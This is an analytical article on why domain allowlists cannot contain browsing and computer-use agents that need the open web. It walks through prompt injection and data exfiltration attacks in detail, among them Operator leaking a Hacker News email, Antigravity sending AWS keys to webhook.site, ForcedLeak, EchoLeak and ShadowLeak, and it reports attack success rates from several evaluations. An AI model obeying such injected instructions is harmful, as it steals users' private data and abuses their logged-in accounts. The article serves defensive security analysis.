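# Why network perimeters fail for browsing and computer-use agents that need the open web

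## Browsing agents, prompt injection and network allowlists

A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a user's task, such as comparing prices, booking a table or completing a customs form. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome. Browser Use is an open-source framework for building such agents.

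These agents act on material that strangers wrote, so developers look for ways to limit the damage when something goes wrong. One common method for AI agents in general is a network perimeter, which restricts the network destinations a program can reach but not what it does there. Typically, the developer runs the agent in a sandbox (an isolated machine or container) with an egress allowlist, which permits outbound connections only to listed domains. This method suits agents that write software, but it suits browsing agents much less well, partly because they need the open web and partly because of the access a user's browser already has.

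### One cycle of a browsing agent

A browsing agent works in a loop. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent observing the page, choosing an action, applying it to the live page and observing again, until it finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

The harness, meaning the ordinary code around the model, first has to convert a web page into input for the model. It can pass on the page's own code, but that can be long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the code for a single shipping form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" runs to more than 100 lines. The harness can instead use the accessibility tree, a summary of roles and labels that browsers maintain for screen readers and similar tools. There, the same field takes up a few lines, with a short reference that identifies it. The harness can also take a screenshot and leave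 the model to find the field by sight. Some agents combine a screenshot with one of the text forms.

The model receives this observation and the user's task, and returns an action. If the observation is text, the action names an element. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) gives the example "click [1582]" from WebArena, a test environment for web agents. If the observation is a screenshot, the action gives the coordinates at which to click or type. The harness performs the action in the browser. The page may open a dialog, submit the form or load another page, and the next cycle starts from what is now on the screen.

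The model often takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page can change in that time. On the Forbes home page, Jiang and colleagues recorded an advertisement that loaded late and covered part of the area where an agent would have clicked, so a click meant for the article could open the advertiser's site. They tested ten open-source agents and found the problem widespread.

A computer-use agent runs the same loop over a whole desktop. It usually works from screenshots and acts through the mouse and keyboard, so it can move between a browser, a spreadsheet and a mail program. But attackers can plant instructions in an application's interface, and the agent has broad access to the system behind it, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. Browsing and computer-use agents overlap. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose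 Agent Are You?* that Claude's and Gemini's computer-use agents can control either a browser or a desktop.

### Origins, sessions and ambient authority

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two pages on example.com share an origin if both load over HTTPS on the standard port, but a page loaded from the same host over unencrypted HTTP has a different origin. The same-origin policy bars code from one origin from reading another origin's content. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

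The same-origin policy restricts reading far more than sending. According to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a page may display an image from another origin or submit a form to it, but the page's scripts cannot read the responses. W3C explains that the policy allows sending because a ban would also forbid ordinary links from one site to another.

Above all, the policy protects the logged-in session. When a user logs in, the server commonly stores a random identifier in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests to that site. The server looks up the identifier and treats the request as the user's. In the internet standard for cookies, Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, so a login can easily outlast the task that required it.

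Barth also warns that cookies encourage developers to rely on ambient authority. For an agent, this is the power it has because it runs where the user is already logged in, not because someone granted it for the task. The danger predates AI, and West and Goodwin (2016) describe it in a proposal to restrict when browsers send cookies. They explain that an attacker can issue commands with a user's authority by making the browser send requests, without learning what the cookies contain. The replies also contain the user's private data, and PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* observes that without the policy a malicious site could read a visitor's Gmail.

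The same-origin policy doesn't restrict an agent in that browser, because it applies to the code in web pages and the agent operates the browser from the user's position. The agent can read a message in one tab and type it into a form in another, and the browser sends the user's cookies with the requests its clicks trigger. Iqbal calls such an agent a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority.

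### Prompt injection

The trick is usually prompt injection, in which text or images that the agent reads make it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a soup recipe, and the page's author has added a line in small type asking AI assistants to end their summaries with the word "turnip". If the summary ends with "turnip", the injection has worked. The result is harmless, but the page's author has decided part of what the agent wrote, which should have been up to the user.

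*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive the user's request and the page's contents as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing things its maker has tried to prevent. Kim and colleagues call the web-page variety "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker leaves instructions where the agent may find them instead of addressing it directly.

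Keeping to reputable sites gives limited protection, because popular sites also carry content from outside parties. Iqbal cites measurements that found such content on 92% of pages; among the thousand most popular sites, the median one drew on 66 outside parties. Any of these may supply text that the model reads. The user may not see that text, since page code, as Kang and colleagues note, can contain material that is hidden or off-screen. Screenshots are closer to what a person sees, but they can also carry hidden instructions. Willison reports a demonstration in which the security team at the browser maker Brave put instructions into an image in text too faint for the human eye, and Comet followed them. Better-trained models fall for such attacks less often, but Iqbal reviews the defences, finds none that eliminates the attacks, and quotes OpenAI's judgement that prompt injection is "unlikely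 to ever be fully 'solved'".

Willison argues that data theft becomes easy once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A browsing agent in a logged-in browser has all three from the start. Brave's team demonstrated such a theft on Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. The user asked Fellou only to open a certain page. The page contained instructions to open Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and then visit an address on the attacker's site with the title written into it, and the agent followed them. This exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, needed no upload or attachment because the request for the attacker's page carried the data.

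The theft requires all the conditions, so removing any one prevents it. Private data is often the reason for using an agent, and untrusted content is hard to screen out. Willison considers the route out generally the easiest condition to remove, and an egress allowlist is meant to remove it.

### How an egress allowlist works

An allowlist is effective only if traffic can't leave the sandbox by another route. Docker's *Network policies* describes agent sandboxes in which all outbound web traffic must pass through a proxy on the host machine, and Docker blocks all other kinds of outside connection. The proxy checks the hostname in each request against its rules, then either connects to the server or blocks the request.

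AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, does the same job with a firewall. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes the design for AgentCore Browser, a hosted browser that an agent operates remotely. The browser runs in a private section of the customer's network and has no public address. Routing rules send its outbound traffic through a gateway to AWS Network Firewall. When the browser requests an encrypted page, its opening message includes the site's hostname in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). If the firewall finds that the hostname matches an entry on the allowlist, it forwards the traffic, and the reply returns along the same path. Otherwise, it drops the connection, and the browser reports a time-out or an error.

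AWS's sample allowlist consists of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, AWS's own documentation and services, and two hosts for Python packages. In the accompanying test, Wikipedia should load and Twitter should not. The firewall still has to allow the first exchange of packets with a forbidden site, because the hostname appears only afterward.

The protection from a network allowlist does not depend on the model's judgement. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* considers an agent that an attacker has hijacked by prompt injection and told to send data to an outside server. The server is not on the list, so the firewall blocks the transfer, just as it would for any other compromised program. For an agent that browses, a short list also keeps it away from most of the pages where an attacker could plant instructions.

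AWS acknowledges that the check has gaps. The firewall relies on a name supplied by the connecting program, which could name an approved domain while connecting somewhere else. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* describes an additional check that the destination's IP address is one returned by a lookup of the approved domain. Lookups need a separate filter, because queries to AWS's name service bypass the firewall and an attacker can encode stolen data in the names being looked up. The firewall also cannot inspect the contents of a permitted connection unless the customer turns on decryption.

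A careful administrator can deal with most of that, but choosing which domains to allow is harder. AWS warns that allowing amazonaws.com, the entry for its own services, also opens public storage and other endpoints hosted on AWS, and it advises customers to list only the specific hosts their agents need. A list can also be too narrow to display a permitted page. AWS's documentation site loads some of its content from other domains, so its pages may not load fully until the administrator adds those domains.

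### Why the method suits coding agents

Coding agents write and fix software by editing files and running commands. They do much of this work inside the sandbox, and the outside services they need are predictable: the API of the model that drives the agent, a code-hosting site, and package registries. Docker's example allowlist for coding agents has five entries, covering Anthropic's API, the npm and PyPI registries, and two GitHub domains. If the administrator forgets an entry, the proxy logs the refused host.

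OpenAI is stricter with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that cloud tasks run in isolated containers, in two phases. Setup scripts first use the network to install the software that the task requires. The agent then runs, offline by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can keep access off, allow a list of domains, or allow the whole internet. A preset list of about 70 domains includes the common registries and code hosts, and users can add their own. They can also allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which ordinarily retrieve information, and so block POST and other methods that submit or change it.

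OpenAI illustrates the risk with an example in which Codex leaks a user's data. The user asks Codex to fix an issue on GitHub, where anyone may be able to file a bug report. In the report, an attacker claims that a script produces an error and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The script sends the most recent change to the user's code to an outside server. Codex fetches the issue, runs the script to reproduce the reported bug, and leaks the user's last commit message, the note that describes the change.

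The ready-made list and the restriction on methods would each block this attack, because the receiving server is not among the listed domains and the script uses POST. The attack might still fool the model, but the data would stay in the container. The list is the stronger barrier, since a GET request can carry data in the URL, as in the attack on Fellou. However, the malicious report reached Codex through GitHub, which few coding agents can do without. Docker warns that allowing github.com exposes an agent to whatever users have posted there and gives it a possible channel for sending data out.

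OpenAI (2026) reports in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that, for its own staff, it allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks certain others (the sample configuration names Pastebin, a text-sharing site) and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Requiring approval is tolerable as long as unfamiliar domains are rare, but a browsing agent looking for the cheapest supplier of a spare part may come across a dozen in a single task that nobody could have listed beforehand.

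## Why a list of permitted domains cannot contain an agent that needs the open web

An administrator could respond to the spare-part search by making the list longer. The argument against allowlists for such tasks is that no length is right. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list the destinations of an open-web task in advance.
2. Any site that receives a request can receive data in it.
3. Serious harm can happen entirely on permitted sites, under the user's login.
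4. So a list wide enough for the task permits the harm, and a list narrow enough to stop the harm stops the task.

Let T be the set of domains that the task needs and L the allowlist. Let H be the set of domains where an attacker could do harm through this agent, either by reading what arrives there or by using an account that the user has there. The agent can finish only if L contains all of T, and the list prevents the harm only if L and H don't overlap. Both conditions can hold only if T and H don't overlap. To write such a list, someone has to know either T or H beforehand, and for some tasks people do.

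### Nobody can list the destinations in advance

*Odysseys* (2026), a set of 200 test tasks for web agents, suggests what people might ask an agent to do. Its realistic tasks draw on 2,380 stretches of Chrome history, labelled by the 248 recruits in the US and UK whose browsing it recorded. Each task starts on a Google search page and crosses several sites, for example to compare products between shops or plan a trip. An administrator could put Google on the list of permitted domains, but the remaining entries depend on what the search returns. *Odysseys* specifically sought long tasks on several sites, so the collection shows that people do such tasks but not how much of their browsing they make up.

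Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, measured how page visits are distributed across sites, using data from several hundred million Chrome users who had agreed to share it. On Windows computers, six sites accounted for 25% of page loads, but beyond the most popular sites, adding more sites to a list increases its share of page loads slowly. The table below combines their figures with those in *crux top lists*, a public collection of Chrome's site rankings. The last column roughly estimates the chance that ten page loads would all fall on listed sites if each were an independent draw from overall traffic.

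| Sites on the list | Share of page loads | Chance that ten loads all stay on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | just under 40% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 87% | 25% |
| 1 million | 95% | 60% |
| 5 million | 99% | 90% |

The last column is too pessimistic for ordinary browsing, because people usually load several pages from the same site in a row. It may be too optimistic for a task that compares ten sellers, because the agent has to visit sites other than Google and YouTube.

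Ruth and colleagues found no natural cutoff between the top sites and the rest, so there is no obvious size for a list of permitted domains. Popularity also varies by country. More than half of the sites that ranked in the top 1,000 in at least one country missed the top 10,000 in every other country studied. A global list of popular sites would therefore work particularly badly for local searches, such as for a plumber or a flat. The figures describe people's browsing in 2022, and agents may browse differently, but an agent that opens forty results seems more likely to reach obscure sites than a person who stops after three.

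Even a list of every site an agent needs would omit domains that those sites need to display properly, because most pages also load content from third parties. *Third Parties*, part of the Web Almanac's yearly survey of how developers build websites, reports that the median desktop page in 2025 made 83 third-party requests, and that the median among the thousand most popular sites was 129. Third-party scripts often load more material from elsewhere, and the median chain is three steps deep. Many of these requests serve advertising or analytics, and a page may work well without them. Others deliver content or process payments, and an administrator may not discover which ones matter until a page breaks.

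Asking the user to approve each new domain during the task would let the list grow, but those approvals may be unreliable. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that people don't only visit the most popular sites, so strict rules produce frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through without thinking. A user who does this will approve the attacker's domain along with the others. OpenAI decided to check whole addresses instead of domains.

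### Any site that receives a request can receive data in it

The attack on Fellou leaked an email's title by putting it in a web address. OpenAI points out that sites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The software may send the request in the background, when it loads an embedded image or previews a link, so the user may not notice.

An allowlist blocks this kind of theft when the log is on the attacker's own server. It fails when the attacker can read what arrives at a domain on the list, as has happened in several incidents.

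In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a theft in November 2025 from Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to follow an online integration guide. Halfway through, the guide contained instructions in one-point type for AI agents to collect code and credentials, append them to a web address and open it in the browser. Antigravity's settings barred the agent from reading the credentials file, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command. It then had the browser tool open the address, which was on webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and see the requests sent to it. Google's default allowlist for the browser tool included webhook.site, so the request went through and the user's AWS keys appeared in the attacker's log.

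Few administrators would choose webhook.site if they knew what it did. Other entries look more innocent. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) goes through some common ones:

- The npm registry lets anyone with a free account publish a package, so an agent can publish stolen data there.
- Google Docs shares its domain with Google Forms, where a link can fill in an attacker's form.
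- Microsoft's cloud domains share the weakness of amazonaws.com, since a wildcard entry for them also covers any host that an attacker has set up there.

Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" preset for agent sandboxes that allows package managers, code hosts and common cloud services by default. Coding agents need many of these, and the same page includes Docker's warning about github.com.

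A permitted domain can also change hands. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Noma Security's researchers planted instructions in a form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers had registered it. Salesforce has since corrected the list.

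Redirects are another route, because a link can start on a trusted domain and forward the browser elsewhere. OpenAI warns that checking only the first domain will miss this. Willison describes a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Aim Labs reported as EchoLeak. Microsoft's rules allowed images to load from every host under the Teams domain, and one of those hosts would forward a request to any address written into the link. A proxy that checks every connection is harder to bypass, because it also checks the browser's second request. But if the permitted site's own server passes the data on, the proxy can observe only the connection to the permitted site.

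An administrator could fix each of these lists by deleting an entry or replacing a wildcard with an exact hostname. That is feasible for twenty entries if someone rechecks them periodically, but not for the hundred thousand that would cover 87% of page loads, because almost any popular service that accepts posts, uploads or form entries could be used to pass data to someone else.

### Serious harm can happen entirely on permitted sites

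Johann Rehberger's February 2025 attack on Operator is the best-documented attack on a browsing agent in a logged-in browser. OpenAI was then offering Operator to subscribers as a research preview. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the agent often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. Rehberger therefore built a web page that sends text to its server as the visitor types it, with no button to press.

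Rehberger then opened an issue on GitHub that presented the page as a tool for combining pieces of text. When the user asked Operator to investigate the issue, Operator read it, followed the link to the page and, in some tests, typed a trial message. It returned to GitHub for the rest of the instructions, then went to the user's account settings on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in. Operator copied the user's private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page, which sent it to his server. Rehberger used the same method to obtain a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

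Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI about three weeks before he published it, and it stopped working in the week before publication. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) later used it as the main example of an attack on ambient authority, because it needed no password and no flaw in Hacker News.

Three allowlists would have affected the attack differently. The strict one contains GitHub and the hosts its pages need. The medium one adds the other sites where the user has accounts, and the wide one allows any site. The last row of the table covers a separate test, in which Rehberger instructed Operator to change the user's GitHub status message.

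| What the agent does | Strict list | Medium list | Wide list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the malicious issue on GitHub | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Opens the attacker's page | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Opens the Hacker News settings | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Types the email address into the attacker's page | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Changes the user's GitHub status | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

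These results apply when the network enforces the list. A ban on the agent's "navigate" command is much weaker. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Rehberger's version of the theft is good evidence for allowlists, because both shorter lists would have stopped it. The strict list would also have stopped much legitimate work on the issue, such as following a link to the documentation of a faulty library. The medium list would still have let the address leak, since an agent that can read Hacker News and write on GitHub can copy the address into a public comment. Rehberger doesn't report trying that. Posting a comment requires clicking a button, which would probably have triggered Operator's confirmation step, but then the confirmation would have prevented the theft, not the list.

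The status change supports the premise more clearly, because no list that includes GitHub can stop it. But the evidence is thin. Embrace The Red reports that the change succeeded once without confirmation, early in the research, and that Rehberger could not repeat it. A changed status message also does little damage, but the same login permits more harmful actions. Meng and colleagues give the example of a request to GitLab, another code-hosting site, that adds an SSH key to the user's account. Whoever holds the matching private key can then reach the user's code. A firewall that checks hostnames can't distinguish that request from one that opens a bug report, because both go to gitlab.com.

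An attacker can also steal data within a single site. Willison discusses an attack that Cato Networks demonstrated on Atlassian, whose software many companies use for support tickets. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks an AI tool to handle the ticket, the tool uses the employee's access to copy internal data into it, where the outsider can read it. The tool used Atlassian's programming interface, but a browsing agent with the same login could enter the same data through the website.

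How much an attacker can do this way depends on what the user can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent in its Atlas browser views pages, clicks and types "just as you would", with the same context and data. The product is meant to give the agent this access, which puts every site where the user has an account into H.

### Desktop programs have network access of their own

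A computer-use agent may not need to contact any site itself to leak data. Suppose a mail program is open on the agent's desktop, and an attacker's instructions tell the agent to send a contract to an outside address. The agent attaches the file and clicks "Send". The mail program makes its usual connection to the user's own mail provider, and the provider delivers the message. The recipient's address is inside the message, so a rule about network destinations never applies to it.

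An allowlist that applies only to the agent's process doesn't cover the mail program. An allowlist for the whole machine has to include the mail provider, or the user can't send mail. A file-sync program creates the same problem. The agent can move a document into a folder that the user shares with an outsider, and the sync program will upload it to a permitted host.

A smaller version of this has already worked in Antigravity. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, hid instructions in the title field of a web page. The agent listed the machine's environment variables, found an API key, wrote it into the address of an image and displayed the image in the chat. When the chat window fetched the image, the request carried the key to the attackers' server. The agent had run no network command, so a rule limited to its commands or its browser tool would have missed the theft. A list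 for the whole machine would have blocked the request, because the attackers' server would not have been on it, but even that list fails when the agent can send data by mail.

Sandbox designers can close some of these paths. When a process in a Docker sandbox tries to open an address in the host machine's browser, Docker applies the network policy first. This check is possible because the sandbox separates the process from the host and the request contains an address. An agent that operates the user's own desktop has no such boundary between it and the mail program. Even *CELLMATE*, a system for restricting browser agents, assumes that the agent acts only within web pages and can't open local files.

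### Three tasks

Allowlists work best when the task never changes. An agent that reorders stock each week through one supplier's portal will only ever need that portal and the few hosts it depends on, so the administrator can list them all. *Building Browser Agents* recommends allowlists for agents in production. If an agent copies customer records into Salesforce, the network should let it reach only the records system and Salesforce, whatever instructions it encounters. The paper calls general-purpose browsing "an unbounded attack surface" and advises against it.

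Many business tasks are like this, and for them the argument's first premise is false. A short list can also cover a lot of activity. According to Chrome's figures, half of all the time that Windows users spend on the web goes to seven sites. Anyone who can write the list should use it, because it stops data from going directly to an attacker's server.

The list still lets the agent order a thousand boxes instead of ten, or change the delivery address. The risk depends partly on who can put text in front of the agent. On a portal where only the supplier writes the product descriptions, an outside attacker has few ways to reach the agent. On Salesforce, by contrast, ForcedLeak's instructions came in through a public enquiry form. The seven most-used sites are no safer, since they include services such as YouTube and WhatsApp, where strangers can post or send text.

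Suppose that someone moving to a new town asks an agent to find two-bedroom flats below a certain rent, on whatever letting sites cover the area. The user delegates the search to find the small local agencies, and can't list their sites without doing the search first. None of Docker's presets suits this task. The Balanced policy would block the letting agencies and allow GitHub, the Locked Down policy would block everything the user hadn't listed, and the Open policy removes the perimeter.

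Open web access may do little harm in the first part of a rental search. If the browser has no logins and the agent knows only the town, the rent and the number of bedrooms, a malicious page can collect the user's budget or promote a bad listing, but not much else. The risk rises when the agent opens the user's mail to arrange a viewing, or fills in an application with income details and a copy of a passport. A previously unknown site may then legitimately need private data, and an allowlist provides no way to distinguish an honest agency from a fraudulent one.

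The third task is an expense claim. An employee asks a computer-use agent to collect last month's receipts from a mail program and a folder, enter them in a spreadsheet and file the claim in the company's expense system. The administrator can permit only the mail provider, the file storage and the expense system, and the agent can still finish its work. But the receipts came from hotels, shops and taxi firms, and any receipt could contain instructions that hijack the agent. A hijacked agent could mail the whole folder to an outsider through the permitted provider, or change the bank account that receives the reimbursement. Although this task doesn't need the open web, the list gives little protection because an attacker can do harm through the few domains the task does need.

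### Blocklists and traffic inspection

If T is unknown, an administrator might block H, the dangerous domains, instead. Kim and colleagues count both allowlists and blocklists among the filters that developers use to keep malicious pages away from web agents. A blocklist stops an agent from visiting a site that has already been reported, but an attacker can register a new domain for each attack or use a respectable one. Willison describes an attack by Zenity Labs in which a support ticket contained instructions for a coding agent to send a secret token to a host under azurewebsites.net, where Microsoft hosts its customers' sites. Blocking that domain would also block every honest customer's site on it. A blocklist also can't include GitHub or the user's mail provider if the task needs them.

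Traffic inspection looks at the contents of a request as well as its destination. In Alger (2025), Lionel Litty, chief information security officer at the security vendor Menlo Security, argues for hard limits on the sites AI browsers can reach and for strict data loss prevention, which uses software to look for sensitive material in outgoing data. If a company decrypts its own traffic, such software can recognise a card number or an access key in plain text, and it would have had a fair chance of catching the AWS keys in the Antigravity attack.

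Scanning requests for secrets is less useful when the private data looks like ordinary input. People type email addresses into unfamiliar web pages every day, so the request that leaked the Hacker News address would have looked like a newsletter sign-up. An attacker can also tell the agent to encode the data before sending it. If the attack instead changes a setting on a permitted site, the request may contain no sensitive data, and recognising the harm requires knowing what each request does on each site.

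Inspection can also fail because the agent runs outside the customer's network. In 2025 the security firm Radware found a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search the web and the user's mailbox. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the attacker sent an email with instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the day's mail, the agent found an employee's name and address in the mailbox, added both to the attacker's link and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's firewall and inspection software never saw it. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and Radware knew of no real attacks that used it. Operator also ran on OpenAI's servers, and only the provider can inspect the web requests of an agent hosted this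 way.

### Banning the agents

An organisation can also accept the argument and forgo the task. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, recommended this in its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the report's central advice to chief information security officers (CISOs): "CISOs must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future to minimize risk exposure."

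Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's analysts thought the default settings of AI browsers put user experience ahead of security. They warned about prompt injection, browsers giving credentials to phishing sites, and sensitive company data going to the AI provider's cloud. They also expected problems that involve no attacker, such as an agent booking the wrong flights or an employee having one complete compulsory security training. A list of permitted domains would prevent neither, since the airline and the training site would both be on it. Gartner thought it unlikely that anyone could eliminate all the risks, and added that organisations with low risk tolerance "may need to block AI browsers for the longer term".

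A ban on AI browsers works if the company can enforce it, because an agent that isn't running can't be hijacked. A bank or hospital may reasonably decide that a faster flight booking isn't worth the risk. Critics mostly doubt that companies can enforce the ban for long. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. An administrator can stop staff from installing Comet or Atlas, but a rule about browsers won't cover a desktop agent, or an agent feature that arrives in an update to software the company already uses.

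Companies also have more options than they did when Gartner wrote. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, from November 2026, describes how administrators can use Intune, its device management system, to see which supported agents are on employees' machines, govern their access, protect work data and set boundaries. A company can therefore ban agents from the payroll department's machines and allow them on others. Where it allows them, it still needs to know how easily a web page can take control of a current agent.

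## How often web pages still take control of agents

If hijackings are rare enough, a company may be able to allow agents on its machines with little containment. Developers measure the risk by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wanted. The lowest rates for browsing agents are now at or near zero, but a rate depends on who wrote the attacks, which model the attackers practised on and how many attempts they had.

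### The case for relying on the model

The best agents now ignore nearly all injected instructions, even in tests where professionals write the attacks and the agent always sees them. Most pages on the open web presumably contain no attack, so the risk in ordinary use should be lower than in the tests. Containment, however, hinders every task because it blocks useful sites or interrupts the user. Employers let staff read email even though some of them will eventually fall for a phishing message, and they could reasonably tolerate the same risk from an agent.

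The attack success rates Anthropic reported fell during 2025. In August, it tested a pilot of its Claude extension for Chrome on 123 cases, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for browser tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The table below adds figures from two system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers 129 browser scenarios, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 110, with ten attempts at each. The safeguard in the 2026 rows is auto mode, which screens what the agent reads and checks each action before it runs.

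| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Results from different tests aren't directly comparable. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse than the pilot had a year earlier, probably because the attacks were harder. But Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same scenarios in July, and attacks succeeded about an eighth as often against Opus 5.

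Greater ability doesn't explain the improvement. In the July test, 29.7% of attacks without safeguards in place succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, but only 0.93% succeeded against the less capable Sonnet 5. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against either model.

Computer-use agents have also become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. In the September card's desktop test, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

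Anthropic tells customers in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that attacks on Opus 4.8 with current safeguards succeed less than 0.08% of the time, which fits the single success in 1,290 attempts in the July card. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic itself ran the browser tests in the table. It also commissioned an outside evaluation from Trajectory Labs and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

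Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or the theft of credentials. Trajectory Labs ran the models inside two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. Both agents controlled Chrome through the same basic browser commands, which Trajectory Labs had built. The agents read text in some tasks and worked from screenshots in others.

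| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this comparison and its models did better than OpenAI's, but the design has strengths. The scenarios were new to Anthropic, and both companies' models used the same browser connection. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. The attacks worked less well on newer Claude models than on OpenAI's, though one might expect the opposite.

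The same choice limits what the zero result can show, because nobody adapted the attacks to the models under test. Nearly all the attacks failed even without safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. In the September system card, Anthropic also used browser attacks that it had first developed against Opus 4.7. These succeeded more often, with 2.09% working against an unprotected Opus 5.

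Ten runs of one scenario are closer to one test than to ten, so a cautious reader would treat the result as no failures in 72 tests. If 4% of similar scenarios could defeat the agent, a sample of 72 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

Trajectory Labs didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser products, such as their Chrome extensions. The 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the zero are therefore not rates for ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome, respectively. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

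Willison quotes an Anthropic employee who thought the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's term for three conditions that make data theft easy, and he wrote that he would love to believe the claim. Twenty days after the announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, who had attacked Operator the year before, had found an attack on auto mode. Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time. The attack relied on Claude Code running downloaded code, so it wouldn't work on an agent that can only browse. But it shows that an attacker who studies a particular product can have a very different success rate than a fixed set of attacks does.

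### Attacks that resemble social engineering

Attacks have changed as models have learned to ignore obvious ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker could once add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow it. The most effective attacks now give a plausible reason for the request and resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access.

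OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, with a list of routine chores and a claim that the assistant has permission to process employees' details. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about a new employee process.

Filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss such attacks, according to OpenAI. The wording may not look suspicious, and a real colleague might send a very similar email, so the filter has to determine whether the message is true, often without the necessary context. Any defence that only screens what the agent reads has this problem, though auto mode also checks what the agent is about to do.

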